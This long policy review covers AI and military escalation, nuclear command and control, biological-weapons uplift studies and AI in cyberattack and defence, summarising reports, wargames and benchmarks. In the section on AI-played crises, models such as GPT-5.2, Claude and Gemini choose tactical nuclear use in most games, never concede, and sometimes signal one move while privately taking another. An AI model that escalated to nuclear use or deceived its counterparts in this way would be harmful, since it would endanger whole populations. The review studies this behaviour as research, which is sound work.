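Horowitz and Scharre cite financial markets and a 2011 Amazon listing as evidence that interacting algorithms can run out of control. The listing priced a book about flies at $23,698,655.93. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other seller's program charged about 1.27 times the first one's price. Either rule would have been harmless against a human competitor, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent each round, doubling them every three rounds.

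The 2010 flash crash, the earlier example of tight coupling, involved far more money. The two US market regulators published a joint reconstruction of it that September. All times are Eastern.

- 2:32 p.m.: With shares already falling on worries about Greek debt, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume and takes no account of price.
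- 2:41 to 2:44: High-frequency traders, whose computers have bought many of the contracts, start to sell them. The price drops about 3 percent. Their rapid trading also raises the volume, so the fund's program sells faster.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.
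- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard triggers the five-second halt described earlier, and buyers return. The Dow Jones index of large companies is down almost 1,000 points on the day at its low, about 9 percent.
- 3:00: Most shares are back to sensible prices. In the previous 20 minutes, investors have made over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60 percent away from those of moments before, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

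The selling program followed its owner's instructions. It treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from computers passing the same contracts back and forth. Deception may also have played a part. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and to placing orders with the intent to cancel them, a practice that prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. An enemy could similarly deceive a military system by feeding its sensors false signals.

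The analogy doesn't extend to stopping the spiral. No authority can halt two rival armed forces the way the exchange could halt trading for all buyers and sellers at once. The exchanges later canceled the most absurd trades, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Regulators could demand records from every firm, but a government won't give its rival the logs of its weapons. Nothing returns a battle to where it started the way buyers, attracted by absurdly low prices, pushed shares back up.

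In other respects, war is safer than a market. Fleets and armies take hours or days to move, and political leaders authorize the largest steps. Cyber operations come closest to market speed, so the analogy fits them better than it fits tanks.

### Confidence-building measures

Since no common authority exists, Horowitz and Scharre consider steps that rivals can take voluntarily. A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as notification or a code of conduct, that lowers the risk of war by mistake. Unlike arms control, it does not require anyone to give up a weapon. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated dangerous maneuvers and harassment between warships and provided for regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre offer their own list of measures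 as preliminary ideas for study and do not advocate any of them.

Several of the measures would reduce the pressure to deploy untested systems. Leaders could publicly commit to thorough testing, publish their testing procedures without revealing what the weapons can do, and agree on international standards. Civilian scientists could share research on AI safety, as American and Soviet scientists cooperated on the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission. But a government that teaches its rival to test properly may face more effective weapons, and has to judge whether it would rather face those or unreliable ones.

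States could sign an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 accord, to keep a clash between machines from spreading. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other, and could provide for notice of deployments and a hotline. Countries could see whether a vessel followed the rules, even though they can't inspect its software. Horowitz and Scharre suggest, for example, that autonomous systems might fire only if fired on first. If every country followed that rule, their machines could meet without starting a fight. The rule would not have helped in the fictional strait, however, because the boat's software had registered an attack.

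States also abandon rules when they gain by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to follow the existing rules for stopping merchant ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued.

Other measures address misread signals. Militaries could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts so that others know they are autonomous. This works only if the marks are truthful and clear, but even operators have misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were. Direct talks between militaries would let one side ask about a drone's behavior before drawing conclusions. Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. This would help most in disputed areas, but a government may fear that staying out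 would weaken its claim.

The broadest measures are statements of principle, codes of conduct and "Track II" dialogues, which are meetings between academics from rival countries. These meetings are not binding, which makes them safe but limits what they can achieve. A code of conduct could leave a country vulnerable if it complies while its rival cheats, and Horowitz and Scharre think democracies are more likely to comply.

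For nuclear weapons, they discuss an agreement that people must control every launch decision, and a ban on uncrewed submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons and return to base. Both would lower the risk of a launch caused by a software fault. The agreement on human control would also rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semiautomatic one, called Perimeter. One argument for such a system is that leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. A state that relies on one might therefore refuse to sign the agreement, or sign it and secretly keep the system.

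These measures have a mixed record. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their Himalayan border in 2020. But both sides generally refrained from using firearms, as they had promised in 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

### From AI to nuclear instability

Stokes, Kahl, Kendall-Taylor and Lokker describe how, by 2025, China's growing arsenal was turning a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia into a more volatile one with three powers, while all three were bringing AI into their armed forces. They divide the resulting dangers into those involving command systems, the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear weapons.

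**Command systems.** Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of people, equipment and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give orders. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate systems for this purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired general Jack Shanahan. AI could therefore be used for many tasks far removed from the launch order, such as sorting radar data or drafting options. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms control officials, describes AI as starting to creep into command and early warning. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that China uses AI for decision-making and situational awareness in radars and early-warning platforms.

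A warning system can miss an attack or report one that isn't happening. False alarms are especially hard to judge because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that the system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1 percent. An officer who knows only that the system is wrong one day in 10,000 might think an attack is almost certain.

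In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in 1,000 a day. The same alarm would then be about 91 percent likely to be real, and a sensible officer would probably believe it. So even a person who reasons correctly is least able to catch a false alarm when tension is high. Automation bias makes this worse. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, interviewed 32 experts. One concern that emerged was that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can undermine the information that person relies on.

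Under a policy of *launch on warning*, a country fires before the enemy's weapons have landed, which leaves its leaders only minutes to decide. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, finds that China has more reason to use AI to process early-warning data because it is developing its warning systems toward such a policy. Better processing could also help officers recognize a false alarm. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of accidental war probably depends on whether governments use the minutes saved to check the warning or to fire sooner.

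**The nuclear balance.** Deterrence rests on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Countries protect it by hiding missiles in submarines and, in Russia and China, on trucks. AI might find the submarines and trucks by combining huge amounts of sensor data. But AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that the attacker would have to do three things at once: prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine within minutes, and find the mobile launchers.

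An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten, if the chances are independent. Even at 99 percent each, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one submarine survives. Assuming independence may overstate the odds of survival, though, because a method that finds one submarine could well find others of its class. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two analysts, lists decoys, camouflage, tunnels and attacks on satellites as ways the defender can respond, and describes the ocean as vast, noisy and difficult for sensors.

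A state's fear of losing its nuclear deterrent can do damage even if its submarines are safe. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a state that worries about falling behind may automate more of its nuclear forces, diversify them or adopt launch on warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident in their second strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. A government that wants its rival to be careful with AI therefore has some reason not to threaten the rival's submarines.

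Conventional and nuclear forces are **entangled** when they share satellites, radars or communication lines. An AI-enabled conventional strike on a radar, meant to blind the enemy's air defense, might also disable part of its nuclear warning system. The enemy could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and feel that it must use its nuclear weapons before they are destroyed. Chinese experts surveyed by the Jamestown Foundation see a similar danger in AI-enabled cyberattacks, which could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

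Stokes, Kahl and their co-authors write that the danger of any of these uses depends on the role of humans, on whether AI becomes a single point of failure, and on whether it favors attack or defense. An AI tool that reads radar data alongside an older system and a trained crew poses much less risk than the same tool used as the only source of warning.

The paper therefore recommends that the US government build up its own expertise, make AI part of its regular reviews of the nuclear arsenal, and work out technical and policy criteria for when to keep people in the loop in every nuclear-related process. The government should invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that make its networks more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking them. Abroad, it should bring AI into talks on nuclear risk and nuclear risk into talks on AI, promote norms for safe use, and consult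 the allies it has promised to protect. It should also pursue crisis-management arrangements with China and Russia, though this is expected to be difficult. The most useful recommendation is to work out criteria for human involvement, because a promise of human control means little until someone has decided which of the hundred-odd systems it covers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports on a chatbot-assisted search of publications since 2022, which found that the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems was negative. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, and that the dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and speed. Similarly, the concerns in the two CNAS reports do not depend on a machine that can launch missiles by itself.

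### Crises played by experts

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, tested some of these ideas in a game with human players. In *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised the fictional Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. The organizers randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had built AI into its national security system. Everything else was the same for both groups, including Purple's moves, which the organizers had scripted to escalate whatever the players did.

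In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange. In the third round, Purple launched widespread conventional strikes, hitting Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. It also threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The groups differed significantly only in how they retaliated after the wide strikes. Players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI chose more aggressive conventional retaliation, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". Those who did know chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. The groups' overall strategy, the force of their first responses and their estimates of nuclear risk did not differ significantly. The difference in retaliation supports Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for measures that give rivals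 some idea of each other's systems.

The game's design does not support CSIS's reading of the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game could not isolate the effect of AI itself, and the researchers acknowledge that they need a version without AI. With 29 players, the game could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. The players also made every decision themselves, without AI advice or machines acting faster than they could follow, so the study provides almost no evidence about a flash war. It does provide some evidence about how officials might treat an uncertain intelligence estimate.

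### Crises played by AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, which the researcher scored on a scale that reached 1,000. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, and the opponent never learned that it was an accident.

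Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of games. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

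GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, with a median peak score of 175. When there was a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won three-quarters of its games. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned this into all-out war. Gemini could see only the result. The escalation to all-out war was inadvertent, although GPT-5.2's initial decision to use nuclear weapons was deliberate.

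The rules of a game may account for much of this. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons when the organizers told Red to settle the dispute on its terms. The players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which difference mattered, and they propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

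In a larger test, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for one decision at a time instead of having them play a game. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country that the model advised and added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 questions. They put each question to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

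In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model. Averaged across models, nuclear threats and use together made up 31 percent of the advice to North Korea and 10 percent of the advice to the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

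The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked a question only once would not see this variation. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it recommended nuclear use most often.

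These figures supersede a claim in a spring 2026 CSIS commentary, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, in which two members of the same team wrote that the Chinese model DeepSeek had recommended nuclear use more than 10 percent of the time. The commentary treated escalation as a particular problem of Chinese models. The August paper puts every model below 2 percent and does not attribute the differences to country of origin, since another Chinese model, ERNIE, chose nuclear options least often.

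None of this predicts what a president would do. The games with AI players are evidence about particular models under particular rules, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. But no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so neither human nor AI players can be checked against a real case.

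The results matter more for the advice that leaders may receive. A model that drafts options for a staff could suggest nuclear threats more often than the staff's own experts would, especially if someone has given it a deadline or told it to win. Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers can also distort its advice. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers in a small sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control cases and proposed conditional cooperation each time. No study described here has tested whether officials follow such advice.

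### The 2024 Biden-Xi statement

On November 16, 2024, at a summit in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement resembles the agreement on launch decisions that Horowitz and Scharre discussed almost four years earlier, but it covers only two countries and is one sentence long.

The statement is a political declaration that commits each side to little else, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It leaves "human control" undefined and does not mention the AI that might process warning data or draft the options from which a leader chooses. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had gone further by promising to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. A dead hand would clearly violate the Lima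 statement, but the statement would still allow a warning system whose false alarm leads a president to believe an attack is under way.

The statement still has some value. China had stayed out of the 2023 declaration on responsible military AI that Washington promoted, as SIPRI notes, so even one agreed sentence was progress. It required little change from either government, since neither is known to have wanted machines to make the decision. Horowitz and Scharre had expected states to sign such a pledge mainly when it matched what they already did.

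The United States and China have done little of substance together since Lima. The annual US defense act that Congress passed in December 2024 calls for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have now made some promise of human control. But nearly a year after Lima, *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) found that both Washington and Beijing were still opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation, according to SIPRI, and the lack of a new nuclear posture review that year made US policy harder to interpret.

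*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes how all three powers are seeking to upgrade their arsenals. Before President Trump met Xi in May 2026, the CSIS commentary proposed two additions to the Lima statement. Each government would test any AI system for escalation bias before using it in nuclear or crisis decisions, and the two governments would open a permanent channel for AI incidents. Leaders could use the channel to ask whether an apparent signal was policy, machine error or someone else's manipulation. Neither step would require sharing model weights, source code or classified data.

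## Biological and cyber attacks made easier by AI

While the wars in the last section would begin by mistake, two other CNAS reports deal with people who might use AI to cause harm deliberately. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, is a companion to *Catalyzing Crisis* and applies the same four dimensions to biology. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by Withers, is about hacking. Both reports examine how far AI could provide what attackers have usually lacked, such as skill or time.

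### Two worries about biological weapons

Drexel and Withers concluded that AI had so far changed biological risks only marginally, but they still took the danger seriously. COVID-19 had caused nearly 29 million deaths by one estimate, and the US government had done little since to prepare for something worse. Before they took up the subject, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" of AI giving many more people the ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack within two to three years. Vice President Kamala Harris had warned that November that AI-made bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence.

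Claims like these combine two different worries. One is that AI will give more people the knowledge to attempt an attack. Terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone individuals have tried before, with limited success, because biological weapons are hard to make and use. Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, testified in 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls". A chatbot could help such people most with troubleshooting. Biologists work in repeated cycles of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result, and a beginner can get stuck when an experiment fails for no visible reason. A chatbot that can suggest the reason shortens the cycle.

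The other worry is that AI will help skilled scientists design more dangerous agents than those found in nature. Some governments have had the skill to make biological weapons for decades, and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons program. But they have had little reason to use such weapons, because a disease is hard to target and may infect the attacker's own troops and citizens. Drexel and Withers describe research that might in theory confine an agent's effects to one region or to people with certain genes, or make a virus both more contagious and more lethal. A government that could target a disease might use it to ruin a rival's food supply or overwhelm its hospitals.

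Drexel and Withers thought the spread of knowledge was the more pressing danger, because chatbots were already getting better at troubleshooting experiments, while targeted weapons depended on scientific problems that might have no solution. Better chatbots matter most for small groups that want to attack but don't know how, and better design tools matter most for states that have the knowledge but see little use for the weapon.

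### Obstacles outside the computer

Someone with perfect instructions would still have to produce the biological agent, store it and spread it, and could fail at any of these steps. Experts who are less worried about bioterrorism stress these difficulties, and note that there has been no major attack in recent decades despite constant warnings. Pessimists point to experiments in which researchers constructed powerful viruses with apparent ease. Drexel and Withers don't settle this dispute, but they write that people often underestimate the practical hurdles.

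The same disagreement came up at a CNAS event that month. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, objected to the impression that AI makes bioweapons easy to produce. She said the work is "very complex, very complicated". Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that people should listen to what AI developers expect of the next generation of models. She also raised the possibility that automated laboratories could do the trial and error.

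Drexel and Withers had a related concern about *cloud laboratories*, which run experiments for customers and so let them pay for skills they lack. Most screen orders for malicious activity, but some don't. There is a similar gap in screening by companies that make DNA to order. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, notes that existing US frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but don't set binding rules for all private suppliers.

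Drexel and Withers think policymakers have underrated the risk of biological accidents by well-meaning scientists, whose high-risk laboratories are growing in number. AI could add to these accidents if companies and countries rush to profit from it, a danger Drexel and Withers consider especially acute in China.

They called it "a fool's errand" to predict exactly how and when such risks would develop. Instead they told officials to watch four things:

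- how well general-purpose AI models can give instructions for advanced biological experiments
- how far cloud laboratories and automation reduce the need for experimental skill
- research into why some people's genes make them more susceptible to infectious diseases
- progress in engineering viruses precisely

Better instructions and more automation would increase the number of possible attackers. The two lines of research would matter more for what a state could build. Both have legitimate medical uses, so a government can't simply ban them.

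Drexel and Withers recommended stronger screening by cloud laboratories and DNA suppliers, and regular testing of AI models across the whole life cycle of a bioweapon. They wanted investment in a more flexible biodefense system and in technical safeguards, including "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They also said the government should consider licensing a narrow set of biological design tools in the long term, if tools with catastrophic capabilities begin to appear. Screening looks like the best of these ideas, because it works regardless of where the customer learned what to order.

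### The virology test and the safeguards of 2025

Within a year, an AI model outscored human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. PhD-level virologists wrote and checked its 322 questions, which often involve images, and designed them so that a web search wouldn't produce the answers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that human experts averaged 22.1 percent and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. On questions from each expert's own specialty, o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the test who works at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, told Time that the results made him a "little nervous", since almost anyone could now consult a nonjudgmental AI virology expert.

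In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

Still, o3 got more than half the answers wrong, and a beginner would have trouble telling which ones. The comparison with experts also depends on the questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of two open-weight models, includes results from another set of 350 virology questions by SecureBio. Every model it compares scored above the human average of 40 percent. But OpenAI also gave the models 108 questions in which someone had followed a published laboratory protocol containing a serious error, and the task was to fix the error. On those, every model, including o3, scored below the median PhD scientist's 42 percent.

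The virology test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent model that scored near the top, therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

AI companies responded before anyone had settled what the scores meant. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Separate AI models check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous help, and Anthropic also strengthened its security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections, but could no longer rule that out. In July OpenAI, also as a precaution, treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent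 could help a novice cause severe harm.

In September 2025 Withers wrote that even moderately sophisticated adversaries could get around the restrictions on AI models. Filters also depend on the company running the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. OpenAI's open-weight models were among those that beat the human average on SecureBio's questions.

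### Novices in a real laboratory

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The organizers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters described above. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no protocols, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group they came from.

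Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely, so it does not show that AI was useless. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the actual rates, they would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

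The partial results modestly favored AI. In the AI group, 69 percent learned to keep human cells growing, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those in the AI group who succeeded also did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit to novices using those models therefore looks unlikely, and a small one is probable but not certain.

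Between the second and eighth weeks, the participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

AI helped much more with biology problems solved at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison. Yet the novices didn't get the best out of the models, which often did better alone than the novices did with their help.

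### How much does hands-on skill protect?

Skeptics argue that experiments depend on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. The gap between a fourfold gain on screen and a possible 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory illustrates their case well. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia researcher, argues that a person's ability at the bench is what matters, not a model's performance on a computational benchmark.

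But part of the trial's disappointing result may come from bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, so poor lab technique seemed to explain most of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 people had started the lab work with a plan that could have succeeded. Among those 29, the hands-on success rate was 41 percent, about double what the original count implied.

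Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. This is good evidence that the trial is a poor guide to newer models. The 41 percent figure is less reliable, because people who chose the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Only another trial can measure how much more a 2026 model would help.

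Some of the same SecureBio researchers answer the skeptics more directly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which thousands of high-school students learn for a yearly biology competition. The Active Site trial partly supports them, since over half of the internet group grew cells, far more than the organizers had expected. However, about 94 percent of all participants did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

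Expert judgment remains a weak point for AI too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The grading followed the laboratory's own decisions, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes a new set of 100 routine tasks. Its makers worried that earlier tests used tidy images from scientific papers and missed the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

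Automation could make some of this argument irrelevant, as Cicero suggested in 2024. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. A user of such a laboratory needs less skill, but AutoDNA still relied on skilled people to build and configure it, prepare its chemicals and help when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. AutoDNA is a clear step toward the second development that Drexel and Withers told officials to watch, but it does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

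By July 2026, policy assessments had become more confident. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) states that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and that specialized design tools can create new proteins and predict the effects of genetic changes. The claim about guidance goes beyond what the Active Site trial found for novices, but it may well be true of trained people using newer models. The design tools are relevant to the other concern, that AI could enable worse weapons, but designing a protein is still far short of creating the targeted diseases that Drexel and Withers considered speculative.

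AI could also raise the risk by encouraging more people to attempt attacks, which none of these studies measured. The Active Site trial could not measure this because its participants had signed up for the work and were paid by the hour. If ten groups each had a 2 percent chance of carrying out an attack, the expected number of attacks would be 0.2. Improving each group's chances 1.4-fold would raise that number to 0.28. If a helpful chatbot also encouraged ten more such groups to try, the number would double to 0.56, so in this hypothetical case the added confidence would increase the risk more than the added skill.

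### What AI does for hackers and for their targets

Hacking requires no laboratory work, and Withers points out that AI faces fewer practical obstacles in cyberspace than in the physical world. A computer can often check automatically whether an attempt to break into a system has worked, so developers can train models on huge numbers of practice problems. Scores rose accordingly, with Anthropic's models going from solving about 20 percent of the challenges on Cybench, a hacking test, in February 2025 to about 55 percent in May.

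Cyberattackers had an easier job than defenders even before AI, because a defender has to protect every program, account and device, while an attacker needs only one way in. Modern software also contains more flaws than anyone can find and fix. Withers thinks AI nonetheless helped defenders more than attackers up to 2025. For instance, most malicious programs can now alter their own code, so defenders can't rely on a list of known programs and instead use machine learning to spot suspicious behavior.

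Withers uses a standard catalog of hacking methods that divides an attack into fourteen stages. The attacker studies the target and prepares tools, gets in, moves through the network unnoticed, and steals data or causes damage. AI can speed up every stage, but by 2025 it had made the most difference to the messages that trick people into letting an attacker in. These used to contain many spelling mistakes, but chatbots write them without errors. State-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China also used commercial chatbots for research, translation and coding. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google monitored these groups and saw them work more efficiently, but saw no fundamentally new kinds of attack.

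AI would make a larger difference by shortening the preparation for cyberattacks, which Withers calls "tactically fast but operationally slow". They run at machine speed, but the most sophisticated ones can take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. This helps explain why hacking played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, since commanders can't know months in advance which systems they will want to disable on a given day. If AI cut the preparation to days, cyberattacks would become much more useful alongside an invasion, and a surprise attack would be more tempting. Attacks that AI carries out from start to finish would shorten preparation the most, but Withers still considered them speculative in 2025.

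AI could also make defenders faster. It can monitor billions of events across a large network, detect an intrusion and respond while it is under way, when human staff would still be reading the first alerts. Defenders can also share what they know about threats, which is harder for attackers who have to work in secret. When a tool finds a flaw and the software is repaired, everyone who uses the repaired version benefits.

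The evidence for these gains was mixed when Withers wrote. Microsoft reported that its AI assistant made security staff faster and more accurate, though it was assessing its own product. The Pentagon's senior information security officer said in March 2024 that he wasn't seeing many good uses. In July 2024, a government pilot study found that analysts sometimes needed a long time to learn the new tools for a negligible improvement.

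### How the balance could tip toward attackers

Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run, so a company can use it everywhere. The most capable AI models are expensive to run, and they perform better the longer they run. If a thorough AI search of one program costs $20,000, a company with 3,000 programs would need $60 million to search them all, while an attacker could search the 30 most promising for $600,000. Withers worries that AI could make these searches expensive again, as they were when they relied on human hackers, and take away much of the advantage that automation gave defenders.

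Falling prices give defenders only limited help. The cost of a given level of AI ability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, so the company could buy the same search a year later for $6 million. But by then attackers may have a better model that finds flaws the old search missed. The argument applies less to software that many companies share, because one expensive search can protect all of them, and most to old or custom-built systems, which only their owner has reason to check.

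Unreliable AI also hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker who tries a tool on 100 targets and fails on 95 has still broken into five. A defender's AI that wrongly locks out staff or shuts down part of the network damages the organization it is meant to protect, and attackers may try to provoke such mistakes. Careless attackers can do wide damage too, as when the NotPetya malware spread far beyond Ukraine.

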